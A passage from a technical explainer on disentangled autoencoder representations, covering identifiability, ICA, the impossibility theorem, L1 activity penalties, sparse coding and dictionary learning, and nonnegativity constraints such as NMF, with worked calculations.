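# L1 Penalties and Nonnegativity Constraints for Disentangled Autoencoder Latents, and How Disentanglement Is Measured

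## Factors, latent units and why reconstruction alone leaves them mixed

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a restricted middle layer. The encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Each number in the code is a latent unit. Training uses no labels and adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt input as close as possible to the original. Researchers use autoencoders to compress data, and also in the hope that individual units will represent meaningful properties, with one unit tracking an object's colour, for example, and another its position. They call such a code disentangled. Two simple ways to obtain one are to penalise the units' activity and to require that activity to be nonnegative. Both methods have long histories in machine learning and neuroscience.

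In a simple example dataset, each picture is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a white disc on a black background. Only the disc's size and horizontal position vary, so two numbers are enough to draw a picture that contains 4,096 pixel values. Size and position are the factors, meaning the variables that generated the data. An autoencoder with two latent units can in principle reconstruct every picture. Ideally, one unit would follow size and the other position, but training the autoencoder only to reconstruct the pictures does nothing to bring this about.

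### What counts as separated

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, distinguish three properties that "separated" can refer to. A code is modular when each latent unit carries information about at most one factor. It is compact when each factor occupies only one unit, though Ridgeway and Mozer allow "one or a few". It is explicit when a simple predictor, typically a weighted sum of the units, can recover the factors.

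A code can have any one of these properties without the others. Give the disc sixteen possible sizes and sixteen possible positions, and consider three ways of storing them:

- Two units hold size plus position and size minus position. This code is explicit, because half the sum of the units is the size and half their difference is the position. But both units depend on both factors.
- One unit holds a serial number for each of the 256 combinations, assigned in random order. This code is compact, since each factor occupies a single unit. That unit mixes the two, and no weighted sum will get either of them back.
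- Eight units hold binary digits. Shuffle the sixteen positions, write each one's place in the shuffled order as four digits, and give each digit its own unit; then do the same for size. Every unit now depends on one factor only, so the code is modular, but four units share each factor, and for almost any shuffle no weighted sum of the digits returns the position.

Terminology varies between papers. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) reviewed the field's metrics in *Measuring Disentanglement* and found that most authors agree modularity is important, though some call it "disentanglement" and call compactness "completeness". Below, "disentangled" means modular, and compactness is a separate, stricter requirement.

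Researchers disagree about whether compactness is desirable. Ridgeway and Mozer argue against including it in the definition of disentanglement, using the example of an object's orientation θ. Two units holding sin θ and cos θ keep 359° and 1° close together, whereas a single unit holding θ jumps at the full turn. The two-unit code is better, even though it is modular but not compact. They add that allowing redundancy gives a network many equivalent solutions, which makes training easier. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a factor such as facial expression is unlikely to fit on one axis.

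### The rotation problem

The difficulty is easiest to see in a linear autoencoder, where encoder and decoder are plain matrices. The code for an input x is z = W₁x, the reconstruction is W₂z, and training minimises the squared error ‖x − W₂W₁x‖², added up over the data. Now take any invertible matrix B with as many rows and columns as there are latent units. Multiply the encoder by B and the decoder by its inverse, as Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, do:

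(W₂B⁻¹)(BW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Every code z is now Bz, but the reconstructions are unchanged, so the loss is the same for the disentangled code and all its mixtures.

A moving disc does not fit the linear model, because its pixels do not change in proportion to its position. So replace the discs for a moment with pictures of the form x = s·d₁ + p·d₂, where s and p are the factors and d₁ and d₂ are fixed patterns of pixels. Suppose the encoder returns exactly (s, p). Choose for B the rotation with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The units now hold

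z₁ = 0.8s − 0.6p and z₂ = 0.6s + 0.8p.

No information is lost, because 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ gives back s and −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ gives back p, and the decoder can absorb this arithmetic into its weights. But each unit now depends on both factors. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) make the same point with faces in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. One rotation changes a unit that encodes the direction of the face into a mixture of 0.75 of that direction, 0.25 of skin brightness and 0.61 of hair length, and the reconstruction is just as good. A nonlinear autoencoder leaves even more freedom to mix factors, because a flexible enough decoder can undo nonlinear mixtures as well as linear ones.

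One might hope that ordinary regularisation would settle the matter. Weight decay adds to the loss a multiple of the sum of all squared weights, λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²). Kunin and colleagues proved that this removes the matrices B that stretch or shear the code but leaves every rotation and reflection available, since rotating a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, went a step further and gave each latent unit its own penalty strength. That does eliminate the rotations. At the minimum, the units line up with the principal components, which are the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most, in descending order. (The "eventually" in the title is there because gradient descent reduces the reconstruction error quickly and then creeps along a narrow valley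 towards the right rotation.)

But principal components need not be the factors, so a penalty can single out a set of axes that are the wrong ones. Let s and p be uncorrelated with equal variance, and let the patterns d₁ and d₂ have equal length and overlap a little. The principal directions are then d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂, and the leading unit is proportional to s + p, which mixes the two factors equally. If the patterns are orthogonal, all directions in their plane have equal variance, so there is no leading direction.

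### What independence adds

Now suppose that size and position are statistically independent, so that knowing the disc's size doesn't help in guessing its position. The units of a mixed code are often not independent. For example, let s and p each be uniform between −1 and 1. The unit z₁ = 0.8s − 0.6p from before reaches its maximum of 1.4 only when s = 1 and p = −1, which forces z₂ to be −0.2. The rotated units are therefore dependent, even though they are uncorrelated.

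Linear independent component analysis (ICA) builds on this observation. It assumes that the data are x = As, where A is an invertible matrix and the entries of s, the factors, are independent. It then searches for an unmixing matrix that makes the outputs independent again. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when this search is guaranteed to succeed. The guarantee depends on the model being identifiable, which means that two different settings of its parameters can never produce the same distribution of data. Linear ICA is identifiable, up to the order, sign and scale of the factors, if at most one factor is Gaussian.

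The exception for Gaussian factors comes out of a short calculation. Rescale s and p to equal variance and rotate them into z₁ = as − bp and z₂ = bs + ap. Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the logarithms of the densities of s and p, and take these to be smooth. If z₁ and z₂ are independent too, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one function of z₁ and one function of z₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Working that derivative out gives

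ab · (ℓ₁″(s) − ℓ₂″(p)) = 0 for all s and p.

Either ab = 0, and the rotation has only swapped units or flipped signs, or the two second derivatives equal the same constant everywhere. A constant second derivative of the log density means the density is Gaussian. Two Gaussian factors of equal variance form a round cloud that rotation leaves unchanged, so no amount of data will reveal the original axes. For any other pair of factors with smooth densities, the data do reveal them.

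All this depends on the mixing being linear. For nonlinear mixing, Hyvärinen and colleagues use a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s to show that any unit, however mixed, can belong to an independent pair. The first unit can be any function of the data. The second is the rank of some other measurement among all the cases that share the first unit's value, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. This fraction is uniformly distributed whatever the first unit's value, so the two units are independent. Non-Gaussianity doesn't help either because, as *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) notes, a nonlinear function applied to one factor at a time can give it any distribution, including a Gaussian.

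Hyvärinen and colleagues describe ways around this problem that require more than unordered samples. If the data form a time series and each factor has its own persistence over time, requiring the factors to be independent across time lags as well adds many conditions, which can make even nonlinear models identifiable. An additional observed variable that shifts the factors' distributions can also make these models identifiable.

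### The impossibility theorem

The best-known version of this negative result in machine learning comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They prove that for any set of two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f that leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged but mix them so that every output of f changes with every input.

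In the proof, f first replaces each factor by its rank, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and stretches each rank so that it follows a standard Gaussian. It then rotates the resulting round cloud by a matrix with no zero entries, which leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged, and finally undoes the stretching and the ranking. In the disc example, with size and position each uniform between −1 and 1 and the same 0.8 and 0.6 rotation as before, a disc with size 0.5 and position 0 gets the scrambled coordinates 0.41 and 0.31. Over all discs, the scrambled coordinates are again uniform and independent, but changing only a disc's size now changes both.

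Suppose a method returns a code that separates size and position perfectly. The same pictures could have come from a generator whose true factors were the scrambled pair, and relative to those factors the code is thoroughly entangled. Both generators produce each picture with the same probability, so a method that uses only pictures cannot recover the true factors in both cases. Rejecting the scrambled coordinates as factors requires a reason other than independence, because the scrambled pair is as independent as the original.

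The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues note that real generating processes may have structure to exploit. They conclude that a method needs a built-in bias towards certain solutions, and that those solutions must be the true ones for the data. (They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.) *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) repeats that such biases may be enough in practice. Linear ICA is one example. It permits only linear mixing, which rules out the curved scrambling function for the uniform disc.

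More recently, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) proved in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that nonlinear factors are identifiable, even when they are statistically dependent, under three assumptions. Changing one factor must always move the data in a direction orthogonal to the effect of changing any other, all combinations of factor values must be possible, and the factors must meet a further technical condition on how they act jointly. The paper's example is a ball on a field, whose position can be written as two Cartesian coordinates or as a distance and an angle. In both systems, the two directions of movement are orthogonal at every point. On a rectangular field, however, only the Cartesian pair allows every combination of its values, because the largest distances occur only towards a corner. The result is better read as an instance of what the impossibility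 theorem left open than as a challenge to it, which is how Simon and colleagues present it. The assumptions about orthogonality and range make the factors identifiable, which independence could not do.

An assumption of this sort can also enter unnoticed. The variational autoencoder, a popular variant whose encoder adds noise to the code, has an idealised objective that stays the same when the code is rotated. Rolínek and colleagues showed that the usual implementation nevertheless favours some rotations over others. It adds noise independently to each unit, a choice they assume people made for computational convenience, and this pushes the decoder towards locally orthogonal directions. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) trained plain autoencoders without the noise, ran linear ICA on the finished codes, and obtained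 disentanglement competitive with some of the best existing models on several synthetic benchmarks. Their theory requires the generating process to preserve distances approximately. They also distinguish between whether repeated training runs arrive at the same code and whether that code matches the true factors. A method can achieve the first without the second, as the principal components did above.

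### Penalties on activity, and the scale loophole

An activity penalty acts on the code itself. The L1 norm of a code is the sum of the absolute values of its units, |z₁| + |z₂| + …, and an L1 activity penalty adds a multiple of it to the training loss. The squared L2 norm is the sum of squares, z₁² + z₂² + …, and its average over the data is the activity energy. Nonnegativity usually comes from a ReLU, the function max(0, a), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A softer version adds a penalty proportional to how far a unit falls below zero. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) remarked that L1 seemed the most natural choice for autoencoders, given its role in the older technique of sparse coding, but that few papers on sparse autoencoders used it. L1 has since become standard in the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to analyse language models. These autoencoders have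 many more latent units than inputs, but only a few of the units are active at once.

An activity penalty is worthless, however, unless something limits the decoder's weights. Unit j contributes its activity zⱼ times a column of decoder weights Dⱼ, and for any positive number c

Dⱼzⱼ = (cDⱼ)(zⱼ/c).

If c is 1,000, the activities shrink a thousandfold, the weights grow a thousandfold, and the picture comes out the same. The L1 penalty falls to a thousandth of its value and the activity energy to a millionth, but just as many units are active as before. A larger c lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum. ICA has the same freedom in scale, but removes it harmlessly by fixing the variance of every factor at 1. Here, that freedom makes the penalty ineffective. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) makes this argument formally for a linear decoder and notes that adding nonlinear layers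 generally doesn't remove the ambiguity. It names one exception, a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activities and sets the others to zero. Shrinking all the activities together doesn't change which ones are largest, but the rule makes the loss discontinuous, which may hinder training.

There are two common repairs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) holds every column of decoder weights at length exactly 1, so that c has nowhere to go. The alternative is to charge for the weights as well. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, include a weight penalty for this reason. How it works is visible for a single unit. Let its root-mean-square activity be a and its decoder column have length w, and let the penalties be αa² for activity and μw² for weights. Rescaling by c turns the total into

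αa²/c² + μc²w²,

which is large when c is very small and large when c is very big. The lowest value over all c is 2√(αμ)·aw. The product aw measures how much the unit contributes to the reconstruction, and rescaling does not change it, so the unit now pays for what it does.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) points out that combining the two repairs makes the squared weight penalty act only on the encoder, because the decoder's sum of squares is constant when its columns have fixed length. Constraints on the decoder's norm can also determine whether a theorem holds. For one of their results on nonnegative codes, Whittington and colleagues originally required only that this norm be finite. In a later correction they require it to be fixed, among other changes, and state that the result fails without the added assumptions. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders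 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends recording decoder norms, because an activity of 1 can stand for effects of different sizes in different models.

Fixing the scale does not prevent rotation. The earlier rotation, with entries 0.8 and 0.6, takes the code (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). The squared L2 norm stays at 1, so this penalty by itself does not favour either code. The L1 norm rises from 1 to 1.4. The same rotation takes (0, 1) to (−0.6, 0.8), which violates a nonnegativity constraint. L1 and nonnegativity therefore both treat some axes differently from others. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) cites them as examples of the added structure needed for factorising data into parts to be a usefully posed problem. But the rotation also takes (1, 1) to (0.2, 1.4), which lowers the L1 norm from 2 to 1.6, so on data with many such points the mixed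 code has the lower L1 penalty. The remaining question is which of these pressures selects the axes of the factors, and what must be true of the data for it to do so.

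## What an L1 penalty on activity does

### Thresholding and shrinkage

Take one nonnegative unit with activity a, and suppose the decoder would rebuild its part of the input exactly if a equalled some value x. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, the best activity is the one that minimises

(x − a)² + λa, for a ≥ 0.

A small increase in a lowers the squared error at the rate 2(x − a) and raises the penalty at the rate λ. These rates are equal at a = x − λ/2. If x is below λ/2, any activity raises the penalty by more than it lowers the error, so the best choice is a = 0. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. In a unit that can also take negative values, positive and negative activities both move towards zero by λ/2, stopping if they reach it.

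An L2 penalty, λa², leads to a = x/(1 + λ), which is zero only when x is. The penalty's slope is zero at a = 0, so if x is nonzero, moving a slightly from zero toward x always lowers the loss. Suppose three units would have activities 1, 0.3 and 0.1 without a penalty. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 changes these to 0.8, 0.1 and 0. An L2 penalty with λ = 0.25 also reduces the largest to 0.8, but reduces the others only to 0.24 and 0.08.

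The penalty reduces every active unit by λ/2, a bias called shrinkage. This makes the reconstruction too small in magnitude, and a decoder whose columns have fixed length cannot compensate. Lowering λ reduces the shrinkage but also lowers the activation threshold, so fewer units are set to zero.

Each unit follows this rule separately if the decoder's columns are orthogonal and have length 1, but units with overlapping columns compete. Let the input be exactly d₁, and let a second column d₂ have an inner product of 0.5 with it. Under the L1 penalty, the first unit settles at 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.2 times d₁. Switching on the second unit would reduce that error at a rate of only 0.2, less than the penalty of 0.4, so it stays off. Under the L2 penalty, the activities are 0.76 and 0.10, so the second unit is active even though the input is exactly d₁.

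### Whether L1 picks the right rotation

So far we have treated the decoder as fixed, but it is also learned in training, and it determines the rotation of the code. A very small λ isolates the penalty's effect on this rotation, because shrinkage becomes negligible and the code reconstructs the data almost perfectly. Among codes that reconstruct equally well, the one with the lowest average L1 norm still has the lowest loss.

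In the earlier example, pictures have the form x = s·d₁ + p·d₂, where the patterns d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal with length 1 and the factors s and p are independent. Suppose the units can take either sign. The unmixed code (s, p) then has an average L1 penalty of E|s| + E|p|, where E denotes the average over the data. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives the units (s + p)/√2 and (s − p)/√2. If both factors have the same distribution, symmetric about zero, then s + p and s − p also have the same distribution, and the rotated code has an average penalty of √2·E|s + p|.

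For factors uniform between −1 and 1, E|s| is ∫₀¹ s ds = 1/2, so the unmixed code costs 1.00. The sum u = s + p has the triangular density (2 − |u|)/4 between −2 and 2, which gives

E|u| = 2∫₀² u(2 − u)/4 du = 2/3,

and a cost of √2 · 2/3 = 0.94. L1 prefers the mixture.

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. With variance 1 its density is e^(−√2|s|)/√2, and E|s| = 1/√2, so the unmixed code costs 1.41. The sum of two such factors has density (1 + √2|u|)e^(−√2|u|)/(2√2), from which

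E|u| = 2∫₀^∞ u(1 + √2u)e^(−√2u)/(2√2) du = 3/(2√2),

and the rotated code costs 1.50. Here L1 prefers the factors.

If s and p are Gaussian with variance 1, so is (s + p)/√2, and both codes have the same L1 penalty, 2√(2/π) ≈ 1.60. The table also includes the earlier rotation with entries 0.8 and 0.6, a turn of about 37 degrees.

| Distribution of each factor | Unmixed | 0.8 and 0.6 | 45 degrees |
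|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.943 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 1.596 | 1.596 | 1.596 |
| Laplace, variance 1 | 1.414 | 1.495 | 1.500 |

For uniform factors, the L1 penalty keeps falling as the rotation increases from 0 to 45 degrees, so it is lowest at the angle that mixes the factors most. The penalty rises over the same range for Laplace factors, so it is lowest when they are not mixed.

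A small rotation shows which property of the factors decides this. Turn the code by a small angle θ, so that the unit for s holds roughly (1 − θ²/2)s − θp. The slightly smaller share of s saves θ²E|s|/2. The added share of p makes no difference on average where s is far from zero, because it increases |s| as often as it reduces it. Near s = 0, however, it can only add activity. That costs f(0)σ²θ², where f(0) is the density of the factor at zero and σ² its variance. Separation is therefore a local minimum of the cost if

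2f(0)σ² > E|s|.

The two sides are 0.33 and 0.50 for uniform factors, 0.80 and 0.80 for Gaussian factors, and 1.41 and 0.71 for Laplace factors. L1 separates factors that are sparse, meaning that they are often close to zero relative to their occasional large values. The disc's size and position are not sparse, because each is spread evenly over its range.

The same result can be read statistically, because the average L1 norm is, up to constants, the negative log-likelihood of a model in which the factors are independent and Laplace distributed. Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*, point out that when data has already been rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance, ICA with this assumption rotates the data to minimise the L1 norm. ICA can choose the wrong rotation if the assumption is badly wrong.

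ICA can maximise a measure as well as minimise it, whereas training with an activity penalty only pushes the L1 norm down. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function can be used to build a measure for finding independent components. For the uniform factors, the unmixed code has the highest L1 norm of any rotation, so an ICA algorithm could find it by maximising that norm.

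### Sparse coding

The idea of learning a code by penalising activity comes largely from vision research. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, orientation and scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether requiring sparse activity could explain this. They described an image patch as a sum of learned patterns, each weighted by its activity, and minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activities. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value, and got similar results with each. Unlike an autoencoder, their method has no trained encoder. It searches for the best activities for each image, then adjusts the patterns slightly.

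Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes. Most of the patterns came to resemble short edges with a definite place, orientation and scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. Principal components of natural image patches instead spread over the whole patch. Training could have lowered the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the patterns to compensate, so Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each pattern during training to keep the variance of all activities the same.

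Nobody knows the true factors of a photograph, so the match with the cells is not evidence that the method recovers factors. Olshausen and Field therefore tested the method on artificial images with known components, and it recovered them even when they overlapped. In one test, each pixel varied independently with a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|). Their tests therefore used the kind of data on which the calculation above favours separation. The method's premise, which they presented as a conjecture, is that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to describe any one image.

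Olshausen and Field's follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), discusses overcomplete codes at length. These codes have more units than the data have dimensions, as in today's sparse autoencoders.

### When the true dictionary minimises the cost

Later work turned the conjecture into theorems. In this literature, the decoder matrix is called a dictionary and its columns are called atoms. The data are usually assumed to follow x = Dα with no noise, where D is the true dictionary and α holds sparse factors. A dictionary is complete if it is square and invertible. The learner looks for the dictionary with columns of length 1 that gives the factors the lowest average L1 norm. This is the weak-penalty limit of the previous calculation, except that the search covers skewed axes as well as rotated ones.

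Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, worked out when the true dictionary is a local minimum, meaning that no small change to it lowers the L1 objective. In one of their models, each factor is zero with some probability and Gaussian otherwise. If the atoms are orthogonal, the true dictionary is a local minimum whenever factors are sometimes zero, but not when they are always active. For two atoms with inner product μ, it is a local minimum when |μ| < 1 − r, where r is the probability that a factor is active. The limit on |μ| is therefore 0.5 when factors are active half the time and 0.8 when they are active a fifth of the time.

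With more atoms the overlaps accumulate. If K atoms all overlap by μ and exactly s of them are active in each input, Wu and Yu's condition is

√s·|μ| < 1 − (s − 1)/(K − 1).

For 100 atoms this permits 38 active factors at an overlap of 0.1, but only three at an overlap of 0.5.

In the orthogonal case, it is enough for s to be exactly zero some of the time, however rarely. When s is zero, a small rotation by θ gives its unit the value θp, which raises the penalty in proportion to θ. The rotation also reduces the share of s in the unit, but that lowers the penalty only in proportion to θ², which is smaller for small angles. The penalty therefore has a kink at the true dictionary, like the graph of |θ| at zero, whereas with Laplace factors it has a smooth minimum.

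But a local minimum need not be the lowest one. Let each factor be zero with probability q and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. The same integrals as before show that the L1 penalty at the 45-degree rotation is √2(2 + q)/3 times the penalty of the unmixed code. The rotation therefore has the lower penalty when q is below about 0.12, and the unmixed code has the lower penalty when q is above it. For example, if factors are zero 5% of the time, the penalty has a local minimum at the right axes but a lower one at 45 degrees.

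Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, give a counterexample with much sparser factors. The two factors are uncorrelated but not independent. Each is active with probability 0.67, but when both are active their values nearly always have similar magnitudes, so those points lie close to the diagonals. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts one unit along each diagonal and lowers the average L1 penalty from about 10.7 to 10.6.

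Wang and colleagues also found a way to tell the minima apart. Under their assumptions about the factors, no dictionary other than the true one can have a kink at its minimum, apart from versions that reorder the atoms or flip their signs. A user can therefore perturb a learned dictionary and test whether its minimum is sharp. The test is uninformative if the factors are merely small most of the time and never exactly zero, since then not even the true dictionary has a kink. (They also show that the conditions for a local minimum loosen when the true factors are nonnegative.)

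Sparsity can also be measured by counting the nonzero activities directly. This has stronger guarantees of uniqueness than L1, but according to the survey in Sun and Huang (2025), *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, the classical results need on the order of (s + 1) × C(k, s) samples, where k is the number of atoms and s is the number active in each sample. For 100 atoms with five active, that is roughly 450 million samples. The local L1 results need on the order of k log k samples, or a few hundred before constant factors.

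Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, obtain a guarantee about the global minimum by changing the objective. They fix the total L1 activity of each unit and minimise the determinant of the dictionary, which is the volume its columns span. Among rotations, this means comparing the product of the units' average activities, whereas the ordinary penalty compares their sum. The guarantee still depends on how the factors are distributed. The uniform factors would still be mixed under this objective, because the mixed units have the smaller product, 0.47² against 0.50².

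Sun and Huang extended the approach to overcomplete dictionaries by combining weighted L1 norms with a volume term. Identifiability requires that each input use no more atoms than the data have dimensions. They note that the optimisation problem is NP-hard and that no known algorithm is certain to reach the global minimum, so proving where the minimum lies does not guarantee that training will find it.

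### The claim that sparsity does not disentangle

Whittington and colleagues included an appendix headed "Sparsity does not promote disentanglement" because readers might otherwise attribute the disentanglement to sparsity. Their main theorems concern nonnegativity combined with low activity energy, but a ReLU, which imposes nonnegativity, also makes activity sparse.

Their first argument is geometric. Two-unit codes with the same L1 norm lie on a diamond with its corners on the axes. Two independent uniform factors fill a square with its sides parallel to the axes. The square fits into the smallest diamond when it is turned by 45 degrees, which mixes the two factors as much as possible. The corner at (1, 1) moves to a corner of the diamond, and its L1 norm falls from 2 to 1.41.

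Whittington and colleagues also ran a simulation with six independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. The network received a random rotation of the factors and learned to output a random linear transformation of them, through one linear hidden layer of 188 units. It was therefore a supervised network and not an autoencoder, although the pressure on the hidden layer is similar. They tried a range of strengths for the L1 activity penalty, and none produced disentangled units. The calculation for two factors predicts this. Changing the factors' range from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] doesn't change the two L1 penalties, which are still 1.00 and 0.94. With six factors, each unit can mix more of them. As a unit combines more uniform factors, its activity gets closer to a Gaussian distribution, and the average activity per unit, on the −1 to 1 scale, falls from 0.50 towards 0.46.

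The same paper includes a case where L1 works. The data consist of six categories, only one of which is present at a time, and each category has its own random input vector. Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a deep encoder, a linear decoder and ten latent units. Of the variants they compared, only the one with their full set of constraints and the one with an L1 activity penalty gave each category its own units. The demonstration is small, with effectively six training examples, but the reason for the result is general. As with the code (1, 0) earlier, rotating a code that has one active unit raises its L1 norm, unless all the activity ends up in a single unit again. For example, spreading a category equally over two units raises the norm from 1 to 1.41.

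L1 separates both categories and fully independent Laplace factors, which are all at or near zero most of the time. Whittington and colleagues treat categories as a fundamentally different problem from factors, because categories exclude one another while factors vary independently, but that difference does not explain when L1 succeeds. The appendix's argument is explicitly about the paper's random variables, which are uniform, and it includes no simulation with independent sparse factors. Its heading is therefore too broad, and the evidence supports only the narrower claim that L1 on signed codes does not separate independent factors spread evenly over a range. This is still enough to answer the objection about ReLUs, since the main simulations used such factors and sparsity would have pushed them towards mixing.

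The category result also means that L1 favors having few active units, whether or not the factors are independent. In language models, where one feature often implies another, this can cause an error called feature absorption.

### Other penalties that go by the name of sparsity

An L1 penalty on the network's weights removes connections, but a unit can still be active on every input. Rhodes and Lee describe the penalty's usual purpose as making the stored network smaller. Whittington and colleagues tried it on their six uniform factors and found no disentanglement.

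Rhodes and Lee penalise the decoder's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent unit. For a linear decoder the Jacobian is the weight matrix, but for a nonlinear one it differs from image to image and can be sparse even when the weights are not. The penalty favours units that each affect few pixels. If the patterns d₁ and d₂ have no pixels in common, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both units affect the pixels of both patterns, and the L1 norm of the Jacobian rises by a factor of √2. This increase does not depend on the distribution of s and p, so the penalty still favours the unrotated code when the factors are uniform.

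Rhodes and Lee tested this by adding the penalty to a variational autoencoder trained on images of three identical dots whose horizontal and vertical positions vary. They scored how well units matched factors within small neighbourhoods, where every factor stays within a narrow part of its range. The penalised models scored significantly higher than six existing methods there, but over the whole dataset they scored no better than the same autoencoder without the penalty. Rhodes and Lee explain that a unit can follow one dot in one region of the data and a different dot elsewhere. This is hard to avoid with this dataset, because swapping two identical dots produces the same picture. They expect no benefit where the factors alter the same part of the image, as the size and position of a single disc do, or where a factor such as brightness alters the whole image.

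Some older sparse autoencoders use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The designer chooses a target ρ for the average activity of each unit, say 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the penalty for a unit whose actual average is m is

ρ log(ρ/m) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − m)).

This penalty is zero when m = ρ and grows as m moves away from ρ in either direction, so it also discourages units from being inactive on every input. But it depends only on a unit's average activation over the data. If ρ = 0.05, a unit that outputs 0.05 for every input meets the target as well as one that is fully active on one input in twenty and inactive on the rest.

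The top-k rule has no threshold to tune and causes no shrinkage, since the k largest activities keep their full size. But whether it favours mixing or separating the factors still depends on their distribution. In the two-factor code with k = 1, the rule keeps only the unit with the larger absolute activity, and dropping the other produces a squared error. For uniform factors between −1 and 1, the average error is 0.17 with the unmixed code and 0.08 after a 45-degree rotation, so the rule favours mixing. For Laplace factors the errors are 0.25 and 0.50, so it favours separation. For Gaussian factors the two codes again tie.

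## What a nonnegativity constraint does

### Parts that cannot cancel

An autoencoder with a signed code can reconstruct a picture by adding too much brightness with one unit and removing the excess with another. If all activities and decoder weights are nonnegative, units can only add brightness. A unit that brightens a pixel must then stay off in every picture where that pixel is black. Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) imposes both constraints, approximating each picture as a sum of nonnegative learned patterns, each multiplied by a nonnegative activity. Lee and Seung, who proposed the method in 1999, claimed that the patterns would correspond to the parts of the pictured object.

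Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, worked out conditions under which this is true. The two constraints are not enough if every pixel is always at least slightly bright. Suppose each picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with brightness anywhere between 0.2 and 1. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce every picture, and each unit then follows one pixel. But the patterns (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) also reproduce every picture. The first unit's activity is now

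(x₁ − 0.2x₂)/0.96,

which is never negative on these data but depends on both pixels. A picture with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 would rule this solution out, because the activity would have to be −0.21. If the data include pictures in which only the first pixel is lit and others in which only the second is, the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only solution, up to order and scale.

Donoho and Stodden's theorem covers pictures composed of several parts, each of which takes one of several positions. For each part in each position, there must be a pixel that is lit only when the part is there, and the data must include every combination of positions. NMF with one unit for each part in each position then has only one exact solution, the true one, again up to order and scale. The combinations can occur at any frequency. The theorem also doesn't require the units to be independent, and they cannot be,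 since a part is never in two positions at once.

To test this, Donoho and Stodden drew 256 pictures of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position, but traces of the torso appeared in several of the patterns. The torso violates the conditions because it never moves. Each limb is always in exactly one of its four positions, so adding the torso to all four patterns for one limb reproduces the torso correctly in every picture. Splitting the torso among the limbs in any proportion fits the data equally well.

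Apart from the ghosts, this code is modular, since each unit depends on the position of only one limb, with four units sharing each factor. This works because the pictures are sums of limbs. An image of the moving disc is not the sum of a pattern for its size and a pattern for its position, so NMF cannot give the two factors separate units.

### Rotating until nothing is negative

A second line of work combines nonnegativity with independence and lets the weights take either sign. In *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis*, Plumbley (2002) assumed that the data are x = As, as in ordinary ICA, and that the independent factors in s are nonnegative and "well grounded". A factor is well grounded if it has a positive probability of falling below every positive threshold.

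Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii (2017), in *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks*, describe the resulting method as two steps. The first is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the data uncorrelated with equal variance. This removes any stretching or shearing and leaves only an unknown rotation or reflection of the factors. Whitening usually begins by subtracting the mean, but here the mean must be kept because subtracting it would make the nonnegativity constraint useless. The second step is to rotate the whitened data until every output is nonnegative.

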